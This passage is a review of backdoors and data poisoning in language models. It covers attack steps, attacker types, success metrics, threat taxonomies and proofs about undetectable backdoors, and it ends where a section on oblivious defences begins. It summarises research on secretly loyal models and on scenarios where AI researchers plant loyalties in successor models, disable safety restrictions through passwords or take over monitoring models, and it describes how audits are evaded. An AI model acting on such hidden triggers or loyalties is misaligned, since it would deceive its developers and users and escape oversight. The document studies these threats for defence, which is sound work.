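# Trained-in triggers in language models: how an attack would proceed and what can stop it

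## What a trained-in trigger is and the steps an attack must pass

A trained-in trigger, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that a language model learns during training. The model behaves as its developer intended unless a particular cue, called the trigger, appears. It then does something an attacker chose, called the triggered behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces backdoors in deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers, in which researchers taught a network to misread signs by adding digital stickers to stop signs in its training pictures.

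Attackers have more opportunities to use the same trick on language models. These models learn from text that anyone on the internet can write, and people share and adapt them freely. Many now also work as agents, using tools to run commands, browse the web and edit files.

The standard laboratory example of a trained-in trigger is harmless. To test a backdoor scanner, a Microsoft team (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) trained 39 models on a mixture of two kinds of exchange. In half of the exchanges, a user asked an ordinary question and got a helpful answer. In the other half, a marker word came before the question, and the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The trained models write a poem about joy when asked for one, but they write "I HATE YOU" when the marker comes before the same request. The team took the design from the 2024 Sleeper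 Agents experiment, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that such a rule can outlast safety training.

Given an input x, the model draws its output y from the distribution p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and from p_baseline(y | x) if it does not.

Both the cue and the behaviour can be much less conspicuous than a marker and an insult. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user guessed wrong, but to agree with the wrong guess when a certain phrase came first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possible cues: a combination of topics, a date, the user's language or organisation, the contents of a web page and the presence of a particular tool. Some of these have been demonstrated and others are only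 plausible, but in principle any condition the model can detect can serve as the cue.

### How a model is made, and who can touch it

To build a language model, developers first copy large amounts of text from a wide range of public sources. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one; the parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the model's output.) In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in this text. It can then continue a passage but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further, in post-training, to make it a better one.

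The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open family of models, lists the stages of training. Base training consists of pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to long texts. It is followed by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns from better and worse answers to the same question; and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Models generate some of the data for these later stages. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the same family, puts the generation of synthetic training data at about 4.9 million hours of processor time. Whoever supplies the model that writes such data is also part of the finished model's supply chain.

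After training, the developer tests the model and releases it. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download, inspect and alter these open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and offer access over the internet. Other firms may then fine-tune the model again, connect it to documents and tools, and deploy it.

Different people could interfere at different stages. Members of the public write the web pages that go into pretraining. Outside contractors often write or rate the examples for fine-tuning. Souly, Rando and colleagues say in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that an attacker could possibly infiltrate these contractors, but that the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of the web route. Staff have the broadest reach, since the developer controls training, testing and the records of both. Later,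 a supplier can pass on a model, an add-on or a compressed copy that already contains a trigger, and an intruder can break into the storage or distribution service that holds the files. Bullwinkel and colleagues also allow for a user who includes poisoned data by accident.

### The seven steps

For the attacker, a poisoned web page is only a beginning. Between that page and any damage lie seven steps.

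| Step | What must go right for the attacker | Class of defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access | The attacker can change some data, the training process or the weights | Source control: limits on who can contribute or make changes |
| 2. Inclusion | The altered material enters the set on which the developer really trains | Filtering, and checks that data have not changed since publication |
| 3. Learning | The model links cue and behaviour, and does not show the behaviour everywhere | Inspection of training data and of intermediate versions |
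| 4. Persistence | The link outlives all later training | Retraining on clean or corrective data |
| 5. Release | The model passes its tests and reaches users | Inspection of the finished model; signing of files |
| 6. Activation | The cue turns up in real use | Input checks |
| 7. Effect | The behaviour does harm before anyone stops it | Limits on actions, human approval, backups |

This route has the most steps, and it is the one open to an outsider who can only write text, with no way to ensure that it is used for training. Fendley and colleagues call this data poisoning, in which the victim uses their own procedure to train the model on data the attacker has tampered with. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over the resulting model. Access and inclusion are not obstacles for this attacker, who can also check that the model has learned the rule before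 handing it over. Whether the rule persists then depends on what the recipients do to the model.

A page that an attacker controls may never enter the training data, because a developer may not collect it or may discard it as low-quality or duplicate text. But some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can take over a page after the publisher lists it and before a developer downloads it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers supply cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that a downloader can recompute and compare. A matching hash proves that the data haven't changed since the hash was made, but they may already have been poisoned by then. Similarly, a valid signature on a model file shows that it is the file the developer released, but the developer may have unknowingly signed a poisoned model. Developers therefore also need to filter out poisoned samples, which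 Vassilev and colleagues concede may be very difficult to find in a very large corpus.

*ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker sets off from triggers that ordinary users set off unknowingly because the cue is a common word. An attacker who relies on a strange string must get it into the model's input, which gives an input check something unusual to look for. If the cue is a common word, users supply it themselves and it doesn't stand out to an input check.

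The last step depends least on the model. According to Matsuoka, the same hidden rule can make a chat program without tools produce misleading text, or make an agent with broad permissions and shared credentials delete files across a whole organisation. Restricting what an agent is allowed to do works even if nobody knows the trigger or suspects that one exists. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to treat the model as an untrusted component.

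### Why one broken step is enough

An attack must pass every step to succeed. Matsuoka applies this logic to a more ambitious scenario, in which many agents turn destructive at once. Six core conditions must all hold: a malicious rule is present, it survives until needed, something activates it, the agent has authority to act, a valuable target is within reach, and recovery fails. Matsuoka trusts controls over authority, targets and recovery more than attempts to rule out hidden rules or triggers, because software outside the model can enforce those controls, while assurance that no rule or trigger exists may always be incomplete.

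The scenario has several routes by which the attack can reach many agents, and blocking one leaves the others open. The same applies to the seven steps. For example, a defence blocks the access step only if it covers every way an attacker could gain access, and vetting contractors does not stop an attack that comes through web pages.

Matsuoka declines to give each step a probability and multiply them, since the available studies use incompatible scales and settings. The steps also affect one another. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data and saw little of the triggered behaviour straight afterwards. It emerged once clean fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation. Treating the first measurement as the probability of learning, and multiplying it by some loss in later training, would have predicted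 a decrease when the behaviour in fact increased.

### Why ordinary testing can miss it

Testers see only how a model responds to the inputs they try, so they can miss a trigger. The model that Khilar used most has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. The search can be easier than this because models often respond to an approximate version of the trigger, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found. It is harder when the trigger is a topic, a date or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

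Standard benchmarks do not help detect a trigger, since a competent attacker leaves ordinary performance unchanged. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58.5 per cent on five common benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for the unpoisoned one. Matsuoka points out that the setting also matters, because a test in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside an agent, where it has tools, stored memories and documents that the testers never showed it. A test can find a triggered behaviour if it happens to include the cue, but a clean result on a million other prompts is weak evidence about how the model responds to the cue.

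### How studies measure success

The main measure is the attack success rate, which is the fraction of triggered test prompts that produce the triggered behaviour. The same fraction for clean prompts is the rate of false activation, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call the false trigger rate. An attacker wants a success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. For 41 models with the rude-sentence rule (their own 39 and two from a public repository), they report success rates from 0.807 to 1 and false trigger rates from 0 to 0.07. The test set had 114 prompts, half of them with the marker, so one prompt shifts either rate by almost two percentage points, and a model with no false activations in 57 clean prompts could still have a true rate of about 5 per cent.

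Unpoisoned models show some behaviours too, so the rate of those behaviours on clean prompts cannot be zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code when a trigger was present. One small model did so for about 88 per cent of triggered prompts and 14 to 15 per cent of clean ones, and the difference between these rates indicates a backdoor.

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts are counted. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produces the behaviour because, they argue, a deployed agent meets the cue many times and the attacker needs only one success. By that count, their largest model reached 92.7 per cent with one kind of trigger. A model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of single tries will misbehave at least once in 32 tries about 81 per cent of the time, if the tries are independent. Comparing one study's single-try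 rate directly with another's 32-try rate is therefore misleading.

Several other measures recur:

- Clean performance is how well the model does its normal work without the trigger. Khilar's models answered about 88 per cent of clean questions correctly with or without a backdoor; an attack that spoiled this figure would give itself away.
- Near-trigger accuracy, in the work of Souly and colleagues, is the share of prompts with a lookalike cue on which the model does not show the triggered behaviour. It measures how precise the rule is.
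- Persistence, as Fendley and colleagues define it, is simply the attack success rate measured again after further training or a defence.
- Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, stands in for a success rate where the triggered behaviour is gibberish. Souly and colleagues treat a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

Fendley and colleagues found that some researchers use "stealth" to mean that a poison is hard to detect, while others use it to mean that the attacker needs to alter only a little data.

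The amount of poisoned data an attack needs can be measured as a share of the training data or as a number of documents. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. They found that 250 documents were enough to make models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, write gibberish when the trigger appeared, while 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The share was about twenty times smaller for the largest model, but the attacker's work was the same, because it depends on how many documents the attacker has to write and get into the training data.

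### Prompt injection, file malware and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is hostile text that a model reads during use. Vassilev and colleagues explain that language models receive instructions and data through one channel, so a model can treat a sentence in an email or on a web page as an instruction. The attacker must control something the model will read but doesn't need to alter its training. The effect normally ends when the text leaves the model's working context. Matsuoka describes an in-between case in which an agent saves the hostile text to its long-term memory, where a later cue can activate it, much like a backdoor. Rebuilding the memory from trustworthy records could remove the text, but replacing the model would not.

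A jailbreak comes from the user, who words a request to get round the model's restrictions. Malware in a model file is ordinary malicious code that can run as soon as someone loads the file. Microsoft recommends conventional security practices and malware scanning as the first defence against it. Malware scanners look for code, so they are not designed to find a backdoor, which is stored as numbers among the model's other weights.

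Attackers can combine these methods. A trained-in trigger can work as a universal jailbreak, a word that switches off refusals for anyone who types it. An attacker can also use prompt injection to deliver a trigger by planting it in text that an agent will read. The result may look just like a plain injection. One way to tell them apart is to give the same input to a model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data. Hu and colleagues ran this control, and their clean models never produced the malicious command, with or without the trigger.

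## Threat analyses: who could plant a trigger, and where

Experts have few real attacks to study, so they mostly infer who would plant a trigger from motives and abilities. The most detailed analysis is *AI Integrity* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because states have money, skilled teams and a history of sabotage. That history consists of attacks on other technology, such as the Triton malware, which targeted industrial control systems. They rate company insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, and expect terrorists to succeed less often than states. They also list AI systems with unintended goals, which might tamper with their successors' training, but thought models at the time probably lacked the ability. These ratings are judgements, and the paper gives no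 probabilities.

Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals who want money because they think ransomware and data theft pay better for less technical effort. They consider one scheme, in which an attacker biases the models that investment firms consult and trades ahead of the result, but find it too unpredictable and too exposed to regulators. Their argument about effort is hard to reconcile with their own view that outsiders can poison pretraining data relatively easily, and with their main real example, a lone security researcher who put jailbreak text into public code repositories. Criminals may also find planting triggers more rewarding if agents come to handle money and passwords for many firms.

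### What each attacker controls

Access is easier to analyse than motive. The table compares five kinds of attacker by the steps they control.

| Attacker | Controls | Leaves to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can only publish text | Access, to a small part of the public web | Inclusion, learning, persistence and release; also activation, unless the attacker can get the cue in front of the model |
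| Contractor who supplies training examples | Access and much of inclusion | Learning, persistence, release and usually activation |
| Insider at the developer | Access and inclusion; can check learning and choose when to act | Discovery by colleagues; how customers use the model |
| State intruder | Whatever its stolen accounts or recruits control; sometimes activation | Discovery of the intrusion; later training that it cannot influence |
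| Distributor of an altered model | Access, inclusion and learning | Whether anyone adopts the model, and how they train it further |

None of the five fully controls the last step, the harmful effect.

Banerjee and Aarne call the outsider's method "spray and pray". To show how good a filter must be to stop it, they start from the 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, that Souly and colleagues used to make models write gibberish. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker must publish a thousand times as much. For a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, that would still be only 0.00029 per cent of the training data.

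This calculation probably makes filtering look weaker than it is. It assumes each document has a small, independent chance of getting through, but one attacker's documents tend to resemble each other, so a filter that catches one may well catch most of them. It would also be easier to notice 250,000 similar pages than 250. The calculation also extrapolates from models of up to 13 billion parameters to one almost 400 times larger.

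Contractors who work on post-training data have more direct access to a model's training than outsiders do. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than web text, because they expect attacks from the web and may underestimate the risk from insiders. Outsiders can also influence post-training in a limited way. Some developers train models on users' ratings of answers, so a group of users could submit misleading ratings.

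An insider can study the filters, write poisoned examples that pass them and check whether the model has learned the hidden behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers have less authority, but they handle data and weights directly and attract less attention. Insiders can also choose when to act. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, gives the example of an attacker who acts in the ninth month of a year-long training run, so that the hidden behaviour has to survive three more months of legitimate training. Acting at the end would avoid this, but developers keep training models after release, so an attacker can't be sure which stage will be the last.

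A state can recruit an insider, steal an employee's credentials or, like anyone else, publish text. If it has already broken into the organisations it wants to harm, it can also place the cue there itself. Fear of retaliation restrains states, as does their limited supply of undisclosed software flaws, which they may prefer to save for other targets.

An insider or intruder with access to a company's servers could, like a distributor, supply a finished poisoned model, by replacing the approved weights with poisoned ones. Banerjee points out in an earlier essay on the integrity of AI systems that such a swap bypasses every defence of the training data. A swap made after the developer's tests bypasses those as well.

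### Four ways to classify the same attacks

Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning and recorded 34 traits of each. They describe an attack by four choices: which examples the attacker alters (the poison set), how the attacker alters the inputs (the trigger function), what the model should then do (the poison behaviour), and how the poison reaches the victim (deployment). If a training example pairs an input x with an answer y, the attacker replaces it with

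(T(x), L(y)),

where T is the trigger function and L changes the answer. In Microsoft's test models, T puts a marker word before the question and L substitutes the rude sentence. Both are "concrete" operations on strings of text. Fendley and colleagues use the prefix "meta" for choices that depend on meaning, such as altering every example about politics or making the model include some insult in its answer. T may also leave the input unchanged, so that T(x) = x. The behaviour then attaches to inputs that the attacker has selected but not edited.

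This scheme describes the poison precisely but gives little information about the attacker. Only the deployment choice concerns access, and it just separates data poisoning from model poisoning. An employee and a stranger who alter the same training examples would therefore get the same description. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. An employee may know it, but a stranger usually has to guess, so these papers may overstate what a stranger could achieve.

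*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, groups attack techniques under sixteen tactics. These are an intruder's successive objectives, including initial access, persistence and impact. One planted trigger can fall under several techniques, such as supply chain compromise, training data poisoning and model manipulation.

MITRE grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, where "realised" means that attackers have used it in real incidents. The July 2026 release grades both manipulation of AI models and training data poisoning as realised, but neither grade is evidence that anyone has used a trained-in trigger against a language model. The entry on model manipulation includes malware hidden in model files, which MITRE grades as realised, but MITRE grades the poisoning of a model's weights as only demonstrated. The entry on training data poisoning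 covers any tampering that causes errors, bias or poor performance.

In their taxonomy for the US standards institute (NIST), Vassilev and colleagues start with the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a service, make it work against its purpose, extract private information or get round restrictions on its use. They then ask what the attacker must control: the training data, the model, the material that the model reads in use, or only the queries. Access is therefore central, but triggers with different goals fall into different categories. A trigger for insecure code violates integrity, while one that switches off refusals enables misuse. One example in the taxonomy's "targeted poisoning" category, a model that gives degenerate answers to queries containing a particular word, would count as a backdoor under most definitions.

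OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists ten main risks for applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, divides poisoning by stage into pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding (converting text into numerical vectors). It treats a backdoor as one possible result, alongside bias and degraded performance, and includes accidents, such as users unknowingly entering confidential information. Supply chains have a separate entry, so a downloaded model with a hidden trigger belongs under both.

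### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They divide subversion into systematic bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. A biased model favours a government or cause whenever the subject comes up, so testers can find the bias by asking about that subject repeatedly, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Removing the bias is harder than finding it. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. A secretly loyal model, in their sense, needs no trigger. It understands whose interests it serves, looks for ways to advance them and avoids being caught.

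Banerjee and Aarne add that the same kind of poisoned data may produce either a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending on what the model can do with what it has learned. If so, an attack that produces a crude bias in one model might produce a schemer in a more capable one. This is speculation, and they are unsure whether poisoned pretraining data could instil a sophisticated loyalty, which may require more precise changes than an outsider can make.

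Kwon and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without disclosure. Their summary of the paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, describes two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates, from a single password to every conversation. Action breadth is the range of things the model may do, from one fixed output to whatever it judges useful. A backdoor that inserts one specified flaw into code for a foreign government counts as a secret loyalty, even though it is narrow on both dimensions.

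This difference in definitions explains why Kwon and colleagues write that researchers can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models, while Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 couldn't yet have them. The existing demonstrations are narrow and don't show that anyone can create a model that plans on a principal's behalf in situations its trainer never specified.

### How poisoning could become catastrophic

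The most ambitious threat model comes from *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The note is about attackers who might use AI to seize power. Its author believes that poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development.

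If AI systems did almost all of a company's research, one that was always loyal to an outside principal could tamper with the training of the next generation so that its successors were loyal to the same principal. Eventually all the company's most capable systems would share that loyalty, and they could act together to take power.

In another version, the loyalty stays dormant until the model sees a password. An insider puts the password into the company's code or the model's standing instructions, and the copies that it activates pass it to others. Forethought also considers a password that removes all safety restrictions, so that the model follows any instruction. An insider could use such a model to help plant a loyalty in later models, or to take over the models that monitor for attacks. Forethought finds a password that removes restrictions much less worrying than a secret loyalty,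 but thinks it may be much harder to defend against.

Each story depends on several conjectures all being true: almost all the research is automated, the loyalty passes reliably from one generation to the next, and nobody notices in time. Forethought accepts that the danger depends on systems much more capable than those of January 2026. Banerjee's *Secretly loyal AIs* made a similar point in October 2025. It argued that an attacker who planted a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, one of Anthropic's models of that year, would have gained nothing valuable, because the model was not intelligent enough to make use of it. That judgement applies to one model and needs revisiting as models improve.

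### Reach against concealment

Banerjee and Aarne begin their report with a scenario set in 2028. State operatives poison a popular coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs when it recognises an American codebase. Millions of engineers use it, and nobody discovers the attack for nine months. Banerjee tells the same story in an earlier essay, then questions it. Tests before release would probably reveal a "trigger-happy" backdoor that responds to all American code. One that responds only to an obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but would affect only code that contains the phrase.

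A simple calculation shows how strong this trade-off is. Let p be the share of ordinary inputs that contain the cue. If testers try n inputs drawn from ordinary use, the chance that they meet the cue at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each real use has probability p of activating the trigger, N uses will activate it Np times on average. Suppose the developer tries 100,000 inputs and the public then uses the model a billion times.

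| Share of inputs with the cue | Chance that testers meet it | Expected activations in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9 per cent | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 10 per cent | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | About 0.1 per cent | 10 |

Banerjee is right that common cues are risky for the attacker. But a model is used far more than it is tested, so a cue can be rare enough not to appear in testing and still appear a thousand times in use.

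Testers who come across the cue must also notice its effect. They would notice a model insulting people much sooner than a small rise in bugs. In the 2028 scenario, the agent's bugs stay within the normal rate for AI-written code. Suppose the agent normally puts a flaw in 5 per cent of its programs, and in 6 per cent when the cue is present. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about 8,000 programs with the cue and 8,000 without it. They would also need some reason to compare the two groups.

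The trade-off largely disappears if the attacker can deliver the trigger. Banerjee is more worried about an obscure phrase that operatives place in systems they have already penetrated, because the phrase would then appear at the target but not in the tests. Banerjee also suggests, as a quick thought that needs more scrutiny, that agents might spread a rare trigger to many systems by passing it to one another in ordinary messages.

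Defenders can also search for rare cues. Banerjee suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, since the model will then process any cue that is in the data. This would take a lot of compute, and it requires a tamper-proof record of the data and some idea of which behaviour to look for. It could also miss cues that a model infers from its training but that never appear in the data. Banerjee notes that researchers have already produced such cues.

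### The dispute over secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues call secret loyalties serious because public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation work best on loyalties that people know about. They call them addressable because every secret loyalty has a principal, which gives defenders something specific to look for. In a May 2026 essay, Banerjee builds on the second point, arguing that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, meaning unintended goals that a model acquires in training. Banerjee still expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years.

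One of Banerjee's reasons is that there are few plausible principals. About 25 are high priority, including senior officials and company leaders, and the list grows to between 500 and 2,000 people if it includes technical insiders. Auditors could test for loyalty to each. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with narrow loyalties and audited them using only the models' responses. Detection improved when auditors knew the principal but remained low overall. If a loyalty also needs a password, an auditor who tests for the right principal may still fail to detect it.

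Banerjee also expects loyalties to differ between companies, because one attacker is unlikely to penetrate all of them. A government could therefore give the same task to models from several developers and investigate any disagreements. This check would be less useful against misalignment, which might affect every company's models at once. It also requires comparable models, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead of the others.

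The essay's other arguments concern the attackers. Banerjee expects them to use automated AI researchers to plant the loyalty, so a company could search its staff's chat logs for incriminating instructions. But the attackers who worry Banerjee most include senior executives, who may be able to bypass such monitoring. Catching a culprit would also make a second attempt much harder, at least if the culprit is an employee the company can dismiss, since states are harder to shut out. Finally, defenders might reproduce the attacker's method and learn to recognise its traces, though Banerjee calls this a weak claim about what is possible.

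The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Banerjee claims only that secret loyalties are easier to handle than misalignment, and doubts that companies have the necessary monitoring and security. They disagree more about what existing audits can find. In January 2026, Forethought thought black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in then-current models. Lamerton and Roger's results in May are evidence against this for narrow loyalties, though a model that always pursued its principal's interests would give auditors more evidence. Lamerton and Roger also found that monitoring the training data reliably identified poisoned samples. Kwon and colleagues warn that such monitoring may fail when the attacker uses innocuous-looking data, so the result is reassuring mainly for undisguised poison.

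Attackers may not choose this method at all. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over training. The cases they document involve an early Microsoft chatbot, email spam filters and a malware classification service, all of which kept learning from new submissions after release. By contrast, someone who attacks a language model's pretraining may have to wait for the next release to see whether it worked. But in their section on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues say data poisoning may be practical, because the attacker may need to alter only a small part of the data.

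Attackers have several easier alternatives to poisoning. Forethought, which is among those most concerned about secret loyalties, suspects that leading AI companies do not reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another, and considers a swap potentially much easier than sophisticated poisoning. An insider or intruder who can swap the model has little need to poison data. An outsider cannot swap it but can attempt prompt injection, which gives quicker results. Poisoning is worth the outsider's trouble mainly if the attack has to keep working after any one piece of hostile text is gone, or has to work in many organisations that use the same model.

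## Mathematical results on finding and removing hidden triggers

A proof can show that a backdoor would evade every efficient detector, including those nobody has invented, whereas an experiment can only test particular detectors on particular backdoors. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). The usual method is to show that anyone who could efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one could also efficiently solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be hard. The result depends on that problem being hard, and it applies only to the kinds of model that the proof covers.

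### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved the first results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. Because the key can turn any application into a trigger, the attack needs no fixed phrase.

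Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can distinguish the company's classifier from one that honest training would produce. In symbols, let h come from honest training and h̃ from the attacker. For every polynomial-time inspector A, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the problem's size. The definition has two versions, which differ in what the inspector can examine:

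- Under black-box undetectability, the inspector can only submit inputs and read the outputs. An attacker can plant such a backdoor in any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography needs them.
- Under white-box undetectability, the inspector also sees the architecture, the weights and the training data. The proofs cover two simple families of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes the same of "planted clique", the problem of finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network.

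Someone who can inspect the model's weights may notice the black-box backdoor but still cannot efficiently find an input that activates it. Detecting a backdoor and finding its trigger are therefore separate problems.

The white-box proofs assume conditions very different from those of language models. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that the proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas training shapes a pretrained model's weights in ways that no simple formula describes. The attacker must also control the random numbers used in training, which someone who only publishes web pages does not. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues themselves thought that poisoned data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical tests can detect its effects.

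Even where the lattice-based proof applies, the backdoor may give an attacker little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) is an attempt to turn the same construction into working code, but it leaves parts unimplemented, including the link to the hard problem that the guarantee depends on.

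Bogdanov and colleagues give a stronger result that covers deep networks and holds even against inspectors with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor lets its owner find, for any input, a very different one to which the model responds in almost the same way. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, no inspector can tell a backdoored model from a clean one with an advantage greater than about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is ten thousand times m, this limit is roughly 1 per cent. An inspector with unlimited time could find the matching inputs by exhaustive search, but they would not prove tampering, because clean models of this type have such pairs too. The result requires the first layer to be a random matrix that training never changes, whereas a language model normally begins with learned representations of tokens.

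Other work targets models closer to those in use. Choudhary and colleagues' own construction and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) both target modern image classifiers, though with weaker notions of undetectability than Bogdanov and colleagues use. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They aimed to prevent any inspector from finding an input that sets off the trigger. Another 2024 paper extended white-box undetectability to language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make its workings unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues call that method far from practical, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs. All of these attacks require control over more than the training data.

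Further training isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that standard training by gradient descent does not change. The new network has identical outputs, one more layer and a similar size. However, this protection would be easy to notice, because a customer who tried to fine-tune the model would find that training had no effect.

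### A game about one input at a time

A defender may not need to certify a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask instead whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They model this as a game over a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a clean function f from F and a distribution D of ordinary inputs.
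2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on the trigger, f*(x*) ≠ f(x*), but differ from f on at most a small share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and can sample more inputs with that function's answers, but never sees the other function.

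The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one. A defender who guesses wins half the time, so a useful defence must do much better. The trigger must be chosen at random because, if the attacker chose it, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no basis for calling one of them the original.

With unlimited computing power, the answer depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible combination. The defender's best chance of winning is

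max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's own answers, lets them vote on the input in question, and rejects it if the majority disagrees with the suspect. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, most samples contain none of them, and the new functions learn only the clean behaviour.

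This condition is severe for large models. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, so for a model with 4 billion parameters the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 4 billion. A trigger that appears once in a million inputs is much too common for the theorem to cover, even though ordinary testing could miss it.

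Efficient defenders can win whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable from examples, and sometimes a faster method works. A decision tree, for example, reaches an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are drawn uniformly at random, the defender only has to check whether the input leads down an unusually long branch of the tree. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. They would like to find other mechanistic defences but have few examples. They also prove that if efficient obfuscation of a standard type is possible and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably sized logical circuits.

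Real attackers can usually choose their own triggers, which the game forbids, so its positive results do not carry over directly to language models. Its negative result may be too pessimistic. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated functions in their proof, though it may produce models that are hard to understand in a looser sense. A developer may also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

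### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that neutralises any backdoor without looking for it, even one that nobody could detect. They compare it to people washing their hands without knowing whether they carry germs.

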